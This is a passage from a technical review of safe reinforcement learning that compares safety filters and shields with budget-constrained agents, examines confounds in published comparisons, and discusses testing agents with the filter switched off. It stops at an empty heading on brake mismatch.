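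The A2C results qualify the earlier advice to penalise interventions. The penalty clearly helped on the pendulum and the quadrotor, the two kinds of task that Krasowski and colleagues had used, and helped slightly with heating. On the navigation task, every remedy made A2C slightly worse. An agent that has to pass close to obstacles will trigger its filter now and then, and a penalty can push it into a detour that improves the intervention rate but worsens task performance.

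Placing the filter in the policy also took 3 to 12 times as much computing time. The difference was smallest on the navigation task, which had the simplest safety check. The extra time comes from training, when the algorithm must differentiate through the optimisation problem. A trained agent only has to solve that problem once per step, wherever the filter was during training, so training time is a poor guide to whether the filter can run fast enough on a real machine.

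## Comparing filtered agents with budget-constrained agents on the same task

Krasowski and colleagues could compare their filters cleanly because all of them had the same safe set. Comparisons between a filtered agent and a budget-constrained one are rarely that clean. The filtered agent usually has a model of the system, starting states that suit the filter, and a filter built before the step count began. If one row of a results table has 0 violations and the next has 400, all three contribute to the gap.

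### What differs besides the method

| What differs | How the two sides usually stand | Whom it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the dynamics | The filter checks actions in a model or simulator and often has a ready-made fallback policy. The budget-constrained agent has only its own experience. | The filtered agent |
| Starting states | Filtered episodes start where the filter has a verified action. Unfiltered ones may start anywhere, even in states that are already lost. | The filtered agent |
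| Whether an episode ends at a violation | The rule hardly affects an agent whose filter works. If episodes continue, the other agent also has to learn how to recover from a crash. If they end, it sees less of the task. | Mostly the filtered agent |
| Tuning effort | Authors tune their own method and often run its rivals with standard settings. | Whichever side wrote the paper |
| Training budget | A filtered agent wastes few steps on crashes, but each step takes longer. | The filtered agent if the budget is in steps, sometimes the other if it is in computing time |
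| What counts as a violation | Some guarantees exclude collisions that other road users make unavoidable. A cost signal usually includes them. | The filtered agent |
| Cost of building the filter | The comparison usually starts once the filter is finished. | The filtered agent |

Starting states alone can decide the result. Suppose a tester places the vehicle at random between 0 and 50 metres from the wall, at a random speed of up to 20 m/s. With brakes that deliver 4 m/s², even a perfect driver would crash in a third of the episodes, because the vehicle starts too close to the wall to stop in time. A filtered agent that starts only from the other two thirds of these states can have zero violations.

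The definition of a violation can have the same effect. Suppose two cars each make 1,000 trips and are each rear-ended by other drivers on three of them. A shield whose specification forbids only *causing* a collision has zero violations. A budget-constrained agent whose constraint counts every collision has three, although it drove just as well.

### Comparisons that failed on replication

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, tried to replicate earlier studies of safe reinforcement learning using the original source code. ("Run time assurance" is another name for a safety filter.) They list three inconsistencies, each of which tilted the comparison towards the safe method:

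- The original authors changed the starting conditions for the safe agents only, so the ordinary agents had to learn the task from a wider range of starts.
- They let episodes continue after a violation from which no real machine could recover, such as a crash. The ordinary agents then had to learn what to do after crashing as well as how to do the task.
- They tuned the settings of the safe method but left those of the ordinary method at a baseline.

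Hamilton and colleagues write that once they had corrected for these, almost all the improvements that the original authors had credited to the safe method disappeared. This is a serious charge, but they make it in their introduction without naming the studies or giving before-and-after figures, so readers can't tell how many comparisons failed or by how much. It also concerns safe learning in general, not comparisons between filters and cost budgets in particular.

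Hamilton and colleagues recommend giving the agent without a filter the same starting states and the same rules for ending an episode as the filtered agent, as they did in their own study of 880 agents. However, ending every episode at a violation can encourage an agent to fail early. In their pendulum task, an episode stops as soon as the pendulum tilts too far, because otherwise the agent would also have to learn to swing it back up. The usual reward for this task is never above zero, so an agent may score highest by letting the pendulum fall at once. They therefore added 5 points to the reward at every step.

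### How much single confounds can matter

Two years later, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) published measurements of some of these effects in *Safety Filtering While Training*. In their main task, a simulated quadrotor had to fly a figure of eight in five seconds, within limits on its position, speed and tilt. They trained PPO with and without a predictive filter, then tested every agent with the filter on.

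One variant used the filter only to reject unsafe starting states and left the agent's actions alone. This clearly sped up learning and raised the final return. If only the filtered agent gets safe starts, its measured advantage therefore includes a gain that any agent could have had. The test also favoured the filter, because it used 100 starting states that the filter had certified.

The gain from filtering also depended on how the unfiltered agent was tuned. The best filtered agent had a return of 214, about 7 per cent higher than the 200 of an unfiltered agent with no penalty for violations. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues then tried several penalties for the unfiltered agent, and the best raised its return to 210, which reduced the gain to about 2 per cent.

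The agent without a penalty needed 2.5 times as many steps as the filtered agents to pass a return of 200. But training with the filter took about five times as long per step, so the filtered agents needed roughly twice the computing time to reach that return. In a slower simulation that included the drone's internal software, though, the filter added only about 14 per cent to the time per step, so needing fewer steps would also have shortened training.

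Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues let episodes continue after a violation, because unfiltered agents failed to learn when episodes stopped there. The permitted region was 5 per cent smaller than the figure of eight, so an agent could follow its route perfectly only by breaking the constraint. The agent without a penalty was in violation at 83 per cent of its training steps, so most of its episodes would have ended almost immediately if violations had ended them. Hamilton and colleagues' rule makes sense for a crash, but it may prevent the unfiltered agent from learning anything when the violation is crossing a boundary that a drone can come back over.

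The study reports no results for a budget-constrained agent. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tried constrained policy optimisation (CPO), the older budget-based algorithm that SB-TRPO modifies, but left it out because it didn't converge on their tasks.

### Unequal information

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) compare a shield with the budget-constrained agents CPO and PPOLag. They call the comparison "not directly fair" because the shield, although it learns the system's dynamics from data, starts with a fallback controller and an invariant safe set that the designer has computed beforehand. CPO and PPOLag start with neither.

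They also compared their new shield with two older ones that need exact equations for a system without random disturbances. To run the older shields, they had to remove the noise from the tasks, which made the tasks easier for those shields. This comparison therefore works against the new shield, while another in the same table favours it.

The new shield had some violations early in training, before its model was accurate, but by the end its estimated safety probability was 1 on all ten tasks. On a task where a cart has to balance a pole while moving at a set speed, CPO earned a return of 152 with a safety probability of 0.98, while the shielded agent earned 31. On a road with a speed limit, PPOLag earned almost the same return as the shielded agent but had a safety probability of 0. Safety probability measures whether an agent avoids all violations, which budget-constrained agents are not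 trained to do. Agent A from the earlier example, with its 25 brief violations in every episode, would also score 0 while staying within its budget.

In the hardest task, a one-legged robot has to hop forward without falling. The shielded agent had no violations and a return of 1,000, just below CPO's 1,005. But Goodall and Belardinelli report that the shield intervened at every step, so the learned policy never controlled the robot. The agent's return came entirely from the bonus for staying upright for 1,000 steps. In effect, the experiment compared CPO with a hand-designed balancing controller.

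*CAPSULE* (2026), which presents a method combining a control barrier function with a learned model, tries to make the comparison fair in a different way, by setting the competing algorithms' cost budget to zero so that all the methods have the same goal. This may put the competing algorithms at a disadvantage, since a zero budget is hard to train with. The methods also still differ in how much information they get. The barrier-function method trains its model on a million recorded transitions before it starts learning online, and a fair count of experience has to include those.

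### The theorem that a filter need not cost reward

Oh and colleagues proved in October 2025 that a filtered agent doesn't have to earn less reward than an agent that learned to be safe by itself, even though the filter forbids some actions. They published the result in conference proceedings in July 2026.

With S\* again the largest invariant safe set, A\*(s) the actions that keep the system in it, and Φ the filter's output, a filter is *perfect*, or least-restrictive, if for every state s in S\*

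$$\Phi(s,a)\in A^*(s)\ \text{ for every } a,\qquad \Phi(s,a)=a\ \text{ for every } a\in A^*(s)$$

In words, it always carries out a safe action, and it never changes an action that was safe already.

The theorem assumes that such a filter exists, that every training episode starts in S\*, and that the system, rewards and filter don't change over time. The rewards must also be bounded, and the sets and functions must meet some technical conditions. Three results follow from these assumptions.

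1. The system stays in S\* throughout training, whatever algorithm produces the policies.
2. If a learning algorithm converges on ordinary tasks of this kind, it also converges with the filter in place.
3. Suppose a policy's return with the filter is within ε of the best possible filtered return. Then, run with the same filter, it is also within ε of the best return that any never-violating policy could achieve.

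The third result is the surprising one, but its proof is short. Let V(s′) be the future reward available from the next state, and γ the discount factor. The best value an agent can get in state s with the filter, and the best value it can get by choosing only among safe actions, are equal:

$$\sup_{a\in A}\Big\{r(s,\Phi(s,a))+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]\Big\}=\sup_{a\in A^*(s)}\Big\{r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]\Big\}$$

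The filtered agent may propose any action, but the filter can output every safe action and no others. Both problems therefore choose the best action from the same set. Because later rewards are discounted, repeating this calculation leads to a single value for each state, so the two problems have the same optimum.

The proof holds only if the filter can output *every* safe action. Suppose the vehicle is 25 metres from the wall at 10 m/s. A perfect filter lets it hold that speed for 12.5 metres and then brake at 4 m/s², which takes 3.75 seconds in total. A filter that requires twice the stopping distance makes it brake at 2 m/s² from the start, which takes 5 seconds. Both are safe, but training cannot recover the 1.25 seconds lost with the second filter.

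The result also applies only in the limit of training, so an agent with action aliasing may take a very long time to find the optimum guaranteed by the theorem. Oh and colleagues leave the speed of learning to future work. The second result holds only if the algorithm's own conditions, such as enough exploration, are still met with the filter active.

The theorem compares a filtered agent with the best policy that *never* violates the constraint. An agent with a positive cost budget may achieve a higher return than both without contradicting the theorem.

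### The test on Safety-Gymnasium

Oh and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated two-wheeled car on two tasks. In Goal, the car had to reach a fixed target inside a square wall while avoiding four pillars. In Circle, it had to drive round a circle as fast as possible without crossing a square wall. They trained every method with five random seeds and compared the results after 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle.

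Two of the methods used filters, both with a fallback policy that had learned to avoid collisions. The *value filter* used a neural network to check whether the car was still safe, and switched to the fallback if it wasn't. The *rollout filter* simulated up to 100 steps of the fallback, with a stopped car as its terminal set. Both filtered agents learned with SAC, an off-policy algorithm. The other two methods were CPO and an unfiltered SAC agent whose episodes ended at the first violation.

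The car had no violations on either task with the rollout filter. With the value filter it had some, because the network was only approximately right, but fewer than with SAC alone or CPO. CPO had the most violations on Goal, and SAC alone had the most on Circle. On Goal, the filtered agents' final returns were as high as unfiltered SAC's. On Circle, the agent with the rollout filter had a clearly higher final return than any other.

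The comparison between SAC with and without a filter is fairly convincing. Both agents used the same learning algorithm, network size and number of steps, so the drop in violations must come mostly from the filter and the knowledge behind it. The filter also didn't reduce the return, which supports the theorem.

The setting favored filters, however. Every episode started inside the wall and well away from the pillars, so the theorem's premise of a safe start was easy to satisfy. The wall and pillars also never moved, so a stopped car was known to be safe. The rollout filter's proof depends on this. In traffic, the filter would need a different safe end state, because a car that stops in the wrong lane can cause an accident.

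The comparison with CPO is much weaker. The main comparison uses runs of 100,000 and 150,000 steps, when CPO was still learning. When Oh and colleagues trained it for longer, its return on Goal caught up with the others, and on Circle it reached the level of unfiltered SAC but not that of the rollout filter. Their graphs mark these later results. CPO is an on-policy algorithm that can't reuse old experience, so a short training run puts it at a disadvantage with or without a filter.

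The methods also differed in network size and tuning. The main text describes network capacity as identical for all methods, but the appendix lists two layers of 256 neurons for the SAC networks and two layers of 64 for CPO's policy. Oh and colleagues tried a range of thresholds for the value filter and kept the one with the highest return and fewest violations, but they ran CPO exactly as released. This difference in tuning resembles the third inconsistency on Hamilton and colleagues' list.

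The appendix doesn't give CPO's cost budget, which could matter a lot. It describes both tasks as ending at the first violation. If that also applied to CPO, and each violation cost 1, no episode could cost more than 1, so a typical budget of 25 would never have restricted CPO.

### The filter's own training

The fallback policy and the safety network had to be obtained before the filter could be used. Oh and colleagues report in their appendix that they first trained the safety policy for two million steps, which is 20 times the number they allowed for learning the Goal task and about 13 times the number for Circle.

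The violation counts cover only the training of the task policy. They exclude violations during the two million steps spent training the safety policy, which the paper doesn't report. The safety policy learned by trial and error in a simulator, so it probably hit the wall and the pillars many times before it could avoid them reliably.

Whether those collisions matter depends on where each stage takes place. If everything happens in simulation, a collision damages nothing, and training the filter takes only computation. CPO's training collisions are then harmless too, so a fair comparison should look at the finished policies. A comparison that does count simulated collisions should count them for both methods. The filter has a real advantage when engineers build it in simulation and then train the task policy on a physical robot. Oh and colleagues' experiment is best read as a stand-in for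 that case, though it didn't include a physical robot.

The rollout filter also uses simulated steps while the task policy is learning. If each check simulates 100 steps, a run of 100,000 steps on the Goal task needs about 10 million additional simulated steps. The table lists what a fuller account of that task would include.

| Goal task | SAC with rollout filter | SAC alone | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
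| Steps to train the task policy | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 in the main comparison |
| Steps to train the filter's safety policy | 2,000,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Simulated steps to check actions | Up to about 10 million | 0 | 0 |
| Violations while training the task policy | 0 | Second most | Most |
| Violations while training the safety policy | Not reported | Does not apply | Does not apply |

Oh and colleagues point out that a filter can serve any number of tasks, as long as the system and the forbidden states stay the same. If twenty tasks shared the two million steps, each would account for 100,000. Even then, each task would take twice as many steps as with SAC alone.

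### Learning the filter and the task together

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, train a harm-prediction network, a fallback policy, a filter and a task policy in the same run, without a model of the dynamics or a separate stage for building the filter. They cite Oh and colleagues' theorem for the ideal case, but state that it isn't a guarantee for their learned filter. Training everything together means that the training budget includes the filter. It doesn't remove violations during training, since the filter learns partly from stored examples of unsafe behaviour. The reported safety rates describe the finished controllers.

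Two of their practices would improve other comparisons. The first is using the same rule for every method to choose which version of the agent to test. In their two smaller tasks, they saved each agent at the same three points late in training and kept the safest version, breaking ties by return. They made this choice on episodes that were not part of the final test.

The second is to separate the starting states from which no controller can avoid a violation. In a simple task where an object has to stay within one unit of the centre, the object was too fast and too close to the edge to be kept inside in 350 of 4,096 starts. Zhang and colleagues scored safety and return on the other starts, and on these 350 they measured how far the object went past the limit. This way, unavoidable violations don't lower any method's safety score, but the evaluation still measures how large they are.

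This works because school physics gives the boundary of the safe set in that task. For a humanoid robot that someone has pushed, nobody knows which starting states make a violation unavoidable. Zhang and colleagues instead looked at the episodes in which every method they tested had failed. This is a reasonable substitute, but the set of episodes depends on which methods are compared, and adding a better controller would shrink it.

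The humanoid test also shows that the definition of a violation can affect a ranking. The robot had to stay out of a region that represented a person, and a fall didn't count as a violation. After a push, the FAITH controller kept out of the region in 85.5 per cent of episodes, against 84.5 per cent for the best of the simpler barrier-function filters, partly by learning to fall away from the person. Its return was lower (80 compared with 115). This is the right priority for someone standing next to the robot, but a warehouse owner who also counted falls as violations might well rank the two methods the other way round.

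On the Circle task for the simulated car, FAITH had no violations in testing, while every competing method had some. These included algorithms that also learn to estimate whether a state is lost, but use the estimate to constrain the policy instead of filtering its actions. They are a fairer comparison than CPO because they have similar information about safety. The result is encouraging but not conclusive, because it comes from only three training runs.

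### Whether a model is an unfair advantage

Supporters of filters can reply that filters are meant to use prior knowledge. An engineer who knows how hard a vehicle can brake has no good reason to let an agent learn it by hitting walls. If a filter can use that knowledge and a budget-constrained agent can't, this is a strength of the filter, and a test that withholds the knowledge doesn't evaluate the method people would use.

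Supporters of cost budgets can reply that a method designed to work without a model shouldn't be faulted for violations that only a model could have prevented. *CAPSULE* makes a similar argument when it leaves out other hard-constraint methods. Those methods typically need known dynamics, a ready-made fallback policy or human intervention, and according to *CAPSULE* they have had limited success in complex environments.

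Both replies are sound for the situations they describe, so researchers comparing the methods have to specify whether the engineer has a model. An engineer with a good model wants to know which method works best with it, so a budget-constrained agent without the model is the wrong baseline. Most filters can't be used without a model, so a filter's zero violations in someone else's simulator are of little help to an engineer who doesn't have one.

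The appeal to prior knowledge is also weaker when the filter is learned. Oh and colleagues trained their safety policy on two million simulator steps instead of writing down the car's equations, and CPO could have been trained on those steps too. The filter's only other advantages were the knowledge that a stopped car is safe and the ability to simulate ahead before each action.

### A matched protocol

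The following rules would remove most of the differences in the first table.

1. Give both sides the same information. If the filter's designer had two million simulator steps, the budget-constrained agent should have two million steps for pre-training. If the designer had a formula for the safe set, the other agent can receive it through its cost. For the vehicle, the cost would start when h falls below zero, while the vehicle is still some way from the wall. A further run without this help then measures how much the information is worth.
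2. Use the same learning algorithm and network size on both sides where possible, and include that algorithm with neither a filter nor a budget. Test the fallback policy alone as well, which would expose a case like the hopping robot.
3. Draw all starting states from one distribution, without asking the filter which ones it likes. Score lost states separately if an independent calculation can identify them.
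4. Apply one rule for ending episodes. End them at violations that a real machine wouldn't survive, and let them continue after the rest.
5. Let one program outside both methods count violations. It should include those that a guarantee excludes, and mark them so that readers can subtract them.
6. Train the budget-constrained agent with a budget of zero and with a few small positive budgets, since a zero budget may fail for reasons that have nothing to do with the task. Then judge every agent by the same counts.
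7. Allow the same number of tuning runs for each method, and choose the final version of each agent by one rule on separate episodes.
8. Continue until the returns of all methods have levelled off, and plot violations and return against total computation as well as steps.

The totals for each task are then

$$V=\frac{V_{\text{filter}}}{n}+V_{\text{tuning}}+V_{\text{task}},\qquad C=\frac{C_{\text{filter}}}{n}+C_{\text{tuning}}+C_{\text{task}}$$

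where V is the number of violations, C the computing time, and n the number of tasks that actually share the filter. For a budget-constrained agent, the filter terms are zero unless it received pre-training, which belongs in the same place. The time for the task includes every simulated step that a rollout filter uses to check an action. Testers should keep separate totals for simulation and for physical machines, because a thousand simulated crashes may be a fair price for avoiding one real one.

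## Testing the agent with its safety filter switched off

Even a perfectly matched comparison usually tests the agent with its filter running, so the result measures the policy and the filter together. Suppose the filter is switched off when the vehicle is 25 metres from the wall and moving towards it at 10 m/s. A policy that has learned to brake still stops in time, but one that always outputs an acceleration of 2 m/s² hits the wall at 14 m/s.

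### How the test works

Filter-on and filter-off evaluation has four steps.

1. Train the agent with the filter in place.
2. Freeze the policy, so that nothing it meets during the test can change it.
3. Run it with the filter on and with the filter off, from the same starting states and with the same random disturbances.
4. Count violations and completed tasks in both runs with one program that is independent of the filter.

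Without the second step, the agent can adapt to the loss of its filter, and the score partly measures how fast it adapts. Testers should also do both runs with agents trained without a filter. Otherwise they can't tell whether training with the filter caused a weakness or whether any agent with the same reward would have it.

| Violations with filter on | Violations with filter off | Likely explanation | What to check |
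|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | The policy avoids violations by itself in the tested conditions | Whether it does its task at all, since a parked vehicle has this result too |
| None | Some | The filter prevents violations that the policy would commit | How soon they start after removal, and how severe they are |
| Some | None | The filter causes violations, for example by stopping a car on a level crossing | The filter's fallback and its model |
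| Some | Some | The guarantee doesn't hold in the test, or doesn't cover everything the tester counts | Starting states, specification, and which count is higher |

The intervention rate is a cross-check on the results. Removing the filter makes no difference in an episode where it changes no action, so an agent that never triggers its filter must score the same with the filter on and off.

### An ablation with 880 agents

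An *ablation* removes one part of a system to find out what that part contributes. In an ablation published in 2022, Hamilton and colleagues tested 880 agents with and without a filter. Their four filter designs combine one of two ways to determine the safe set with one of two ways to intervene. An *explicit* design has a formula for the safe set, while an *implicit* one simulates a backup controller, as a rollout filter does. A *simplex* design switches to the backup controller when it rejects an action, while an *active set-invariance filter* uses the quadratic program of a control barrier function.

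They trained agents in five ways:

- without a filter or a penalty
- without a filter, but with a penalty for violations (the plain penalty)
- with a filter and no penalty
- with a filter and a penalty for each intervention
- with a filter, learning from the executed action instead of the proposed one

The three tasks were balancing a pendulum and docking a spacecraft in two and in three dimensions. The spacecraft starts at rest, 100 to 150 metres from its target, and must come within 20 metres at less than 0.2 m/s. On the way it must obey a speed limit that falls from about 0.5 m/s at 150 metres to 0.24 m/s at 20 metres. For the pendulum, Hamilton and colleagues used only one filter design and four of the five training methods. They used two learning algorithms, PPO and SAC, for a total of 88 setups. They trained ten agents per setup, each with a different random seed, and tested every agent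 on 100 episodes with the filter on and off.

The table shows the docking results for PPO with the implicit simplex filter. Success is the share of episodes in which the craft docked.

| Task | Training | Success, filter on | Success, filter off | Violations per episode, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D | No filter, no penalty | 0.73 | 0.27 | 144 |
| 2D | No filter, plain penalty | 0.91 | 0.93 | 1.0 |
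| 2D | Filter, no penalty | 0.92 | 0.34 | 148 |
| 2D | Filter, intervention penalty | 0.73 | 0.46 | 148 |
| 2D | Filter, executed action | 0.02 | 0.00 | 90 |
| 3D | No filter, no penalty | 0.35 | 0.27 | 149 |
| 3D | No filter, plain penalty | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.9 |
| 3D | Filter, no penalty | 0.50 | 0.44 | 152 |
| 3D | Filter, intervention penalty | 0.89 | 0.92 | 1.2 |
| 3D | Filter, executed action | 0.03 | 0.00 | 15 |

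In two dimensions, agents trained with the filter but no intervention penalty docked in 92 per cent of episodes with the filter on and 34 per cent with it off. Hamilton and colleagues call such agents *dependent*, because they need the filter to be safe and successful. In three dimensions, agents trained with an intervention penalty did about as well without the filter (0.92) as with it (0.89).

Hamilton and colleagues write that only agents trained with a filter can become dependent on it. Yet in the first row, agents trained without one also docked far more often with the filter than without it (0.73 against 0.27). Without it, they had about as many violations as the dependent agents. Neither group was penalized for speeding during training, so the dependent agents may not have learned anything bad from the filter. It kept them slow, and their reward gave them no incentive to slow down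 on their own. Action aliasing would have the same effect.

An agent's success rate can hide its dependence on the filter, because a spacecraft can break the speed limit during its approach and still slow down in time to dock. In the two-dimensional task, agents trained with the explicit simplex filter and no penalty succeeded almost as often with the filter off (0.83) as with it on (0.85). But with it off, they broke the speed limit 155 times in an average episode of 230 steps.

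The intervention penalty worked in three dimensions but not in two, at least with this filter. It may have been too small. Each intervention deducted 0.001 points, so the 2D agents lost about 0.1 points for their 108 interventions per episode, compared with the 1 point they could gain by docking. Hamilton and colleagues left the size of the penalty to future work.

#### Which agents became dependent

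Hamilton and colleagues say that whether an agent becomes dependent is a matter of chance and varies with the random seed. As evidence they cite the larger standard deviations in the dependent rows, such as 0.47 for a success rate of 0.34. But if every episode counts as 0 or 1, a mean of 0.34 always has a standard deviation of 0.47, whether all ten agents docked in a third of their episodes or a third of the agents always docked and the rest never did. Hamilton and colleagues had the individual runs, so they may well be right, but showing it would require a separate score for each agent.

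They also found dependence on the filter more often with PPO than with SAC. That comparison is hard to interpret for docking, because SAC agents hardly ever docked. In two dimensions their success rate was below 6 per cent in every setup, with or without a filter, so removing the filter could not lower it much. SAC agents trained with a filter but no penalty still had 250 to 400 violations per episode when the filter was switched off.

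The pendulum results were much better. All PPO agents balanced it for the full 200 steps with and without the filter, except those that learned from executed actions, which lasted 65 steps on average without it. The filter never intervened when the other agents were tested with it on, so they did not depend on it.

#### Possible violations with the filter on

The docking results report interventions with the filter on and violations with it off, so they don't directly confirm that the filters worked. Comparing the two suggests that some didn't work perfectly. In three dimensions with the explicit simplex filter, agents with an intervention penalty triggered no interventions in 1,000 episodes, yet they had about one violation per episode with the filter off. If the filter never intervened, the filter-on runs should have about as many violations as the filter-off runs. Perhaps the filter and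 the violation counter used slightly different limits.

In two dimensions, agents trained with the explicit barrier-function filter but no penalty had an average return of −18.8 with the filter on, even though they docked in 96 per cent of those episodes. Interventions took only about 0.3 points off the return, while each step above the speed limit took off at least 0.1. The return therefore suggests up to 200 speeding steps per episode with the filter on, though the excess speed may have been tiny.

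#### Why the plain penalty came first

Hamilton and colleagues rank the training methods by how well the agents perform without a filter, and if two methods are close, they prefer the one that learns faster. By this measure, the plain penalty was "consistently among the best". The intervention penalty came second, though with PPO it often did better than the plain penalty.

The measure favours the plain penalty in several ways. Agents with a plain penalty trained without a filter, so they are tested in the conditions they trained in. A filtered agent has seldom or never left the safe set, so it has had little or no chance to learn what happens outside it. The test return also includes the deduction for speeding, which the plain-penalty agents had trained to avoid. That deduction is at least a hundred times the intervention penalty, so the two groups had very unequal incentives. The ranking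 also leaves out violations during training, and preventing those is the main reason for using a filter.

Testing with the filter on can reverse the ranking of training methods. In the two-dimensional docking task with the explicit barrier-function filter, agents trained with the filter and no penalty docked in 96 per cent of episodes when tested with the filter on, while those trained with only the penalty docked in 68 per cent. With the filter off, the rates were 23 and 69 per cent, respectively.

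Hamilton and colleagues recommend the explicit simplex design for training agents that will have to run without a safety filter. They think it works better because it intervenes only at the last moment, so the agent explores more on its own and collects more varied experience.

### Taking a shield away gradually

A designer can prepare an agent to eventually run without its filter. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) uses six grid worlds in which the agent doesn't know exactly where it is. In one, a rover has to cross the grid without running out of fuel. The shield makes the rover turn back and refuel whenever it has any chance of being stranded, so it may never finish crossing in a short episode.

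Carr and colleagues give two reasons for removing a shield. The shield may be too cautious when the harm it prevents is unfortunate but not critical, and a policy that runs without a shield is easier to verify formally. They removed the shield after 1,000 of 5,000 training episodes, either all at once or gradually, by applying it with a probability that fell from 1 towards 0. While the shield fades, the agent occasionally takes a forbidden action and loses reward for it, so the agent can learn what the shield had been preventing.

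| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed at once | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

The numbers are averages over the six tasks. (The caption calls them violations per episode, but an episode can contain at most one, so they must be totals.)

Suddenly removing the shield caused many violations, though fewer than training without a shield. Because this shield was preemptive, the agent had no experience to correct its estimates of the value of unsafe actions, so those estimates were more or less arbitrary when the actions became available again.

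Gradual removal did far better, partly because the shield was still blocking many unsafe actions while it was being removed. The 5 violations after learning are therefore stronger evidence of the agents' own safety than the 27 during it. Because the agents kept learning after the shield was gone, the experiment measures how many violations they commit while learning to act without it, rather than how safe a frozen policy is.

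### A bound on risk without the filter

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021) planned from the start to deploy the agent without its filter. They point out that some filters need resources available only during training, such as heavy computation for planning. Their filter compares the risk of taking the proposed action and then following a backup policy with the risk of following the backup policy immediately. If the first risk exceeds the second by more than a threshold η, the backup policy takes over.

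For the agent, the episode then ends with a reward of −1 and no chance to earn more. Wagener and colleagues prove that the best policy under this rule never triggers the filter. Such a policy behaves the same way with the filter switched off, as the cross-check above implies.

A real agent is never quite optimal, so they also bound its risk when it runs alone. In slightly simplified form:

$$\text{risk without filter}\ \le\ \text{risk of backup policy}+\frac{\sigma+\eta}{1-\gamma}+\varepsilon$$

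Here risk is the discounted probability of failure from the usual starting states, and the backup policy's risk is the filter's estimate. σ allows for errors in the filter's risk estimates, γ is the discount factor, and ε is how far the agent's return in training falls short of the best possible return.

The bound can be loose. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1 per step, returns can be as high as 100. An agent 1 point short of the best return has ε = 1, and the bound then allows a failure in every episode. The bound falls to about 2 per cent if, for example, the backup policy has a risk of 0.1 per cent, the threshold is 0.0001, the risk estimates are perfect and the agent is within 0.01 points of the optimum. A larger penalty would help, because the last term is really ε divided by the size of the penalty, but it also weakens the paper's bound on how much reward the agent may lose.

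In simulated robot tasks, Wagener and colleagues report far fewer violations during training than with standard constrained methods. They also report that the finished policies ran safely without intervention. The theorem limits the probability of failure but doesn't guarantee that it is zero.

### Removing the filter from training as well

An ablation in *Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily two different tests can be confused. The agents learn to choose both a command and how long to hold it. Longer holds reduce communication between controller and machine. A filter predicts the next state and, if that state looks unsafe, substitutes a backup command with the shortest hold.

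When Haroon and colleagues disabled the filter and its penalty, the average hold fell on all three of their smaller tasks, from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds for a pendulum, from 0.308 to 0.167 for a pole on a cart, and from 0.281 to 0.222 for a quadrotor moving in a plane. The cart-pole and the quadrotor also strayed further from their targets.

In this ablation, the agents without a filter had apparently trained without one too. A further experiment, with a quadrotor in three dimensions, supports that reading. The trained agent never triggered its filter, so switching the filter off at test time could not have changed anything. Yet the version without a filter tilted about twice as much, so the difference must come from training. The ablation is good evidence that the filter helps these agents learn, but it doesn't measure how a policy trained with the filter behaves without it.

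### Whether the filter-off score matters

People who see the filter as part of the deployed system consider the filter-off score irrelevant, because the safety proof covers the policy and filter together. So does Oh and colleagues' theorem that a perfect filter does not reduce reward. Requiring a good filter-off score may also produce an agent that stays too far from the safety boundary and does its task less well.

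Haroon and colleagues' results give this side some support. Their filter seemed almost unnecessary in normal conditions, where the cart-pole agent triggered it at only 0.04 per cent of steps. When they reduced the mass to 70 per cent of its normal value, the rate rose to 14 per cent and the system stayed stable.

The argument for testing with the filter off is that filters fail and people remove them. A solver may find no solution, a calculation may miss its deadline, or an operator may switch off a filter that keeps stopping the machine. The filter-off score measures how much protection remains in those cases.

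Which side is right depends on the deployment:

- If the policy will run on a machine without the filter, the filter-off score is the main result. If the filter is always there and the operator can't disable it, the score matters only for faults.
- If the agent's raw command goes straight to the motors when the filter fails, the policy has to be safe by itself. If a verified fallback takes over, the policy's proposals never reach the machine.
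- If a sensor fault disables the filter, it may also blind the policy. A filter-off test with perfect sensors would then be too optimistic.
- If outages are short, a test that leaves the filter off for whole episodes may be too harsh. The tester should interrupt the filter for as long as a real outage lasts, starting from states that the filtered agent actually visits.

Even a short outage can matter near the boundary. Suppose the vehicle is 12.5 metres from the wall at 10 m/s, where it needs full braking at 4 m/s² to avoid a collision, and the filter misses one decision lasting a tenth of a second. If the policy proposes accelerating at 2 m/s² and the motors carry out that command, the vehicle will hit the wall at about 3.5 m/s, even if the filter applies full braking from the next step on. If the policy proposes full braking, or if the machine brakes fully whenever the filter gives no output,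 the missed decision will not cause a collision.

For rare outages, the added risk per episode is roughly

$$P(\text{violation})\approx T\,q\,p$$

where T is the number of steps, q the probability that an outage starts at any one step, and p the probability that an outage leads to a violation. With 1,000 steps and one outage per 100,000 steps, a policy that turns half of its outages into violations adds a violation in about one episode in 200. With a policy that does so in one outage out of a hundred, the figure is one in 10,000. Engineers have to estimate q from the filter's hardware and software, while p comes from the test with short outages. If a verified fallback takes over during every outage, p depends on the fallback instead of the policy.

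## Testing a guarantee when its model is wrong

A filter can also fail while running as designed, because the machine doesn't behave as the filter's model predicts. Most simulated tests can't reveal this. If the simulator and the filter use the same equations, the filter's predictions all come true, so the test checks only the mathematics and the code, not whether the model describes a real vehicle. Such a test is still worth running because it can expose a sign error, a faulty solver or a function that looks up the wrong state.

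The demonstrations by Pranger and Könighofer don't test a shield with a wrong model, because their software generates the model directly from the grid world. In one world, the agent crosses slippery tiles beside lava and has a 10 per cent chance of slipping north or south. Over five training runs per setting, there were still a small number of violations with shields set to risk thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001. Since the model was exact, these violations presumably come from the risk that the thresholds permit. The experiment doesn't measure how many violations would occur if the tiles were more slippery than in the shield's model.

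### Brakes that are weaker than assumed

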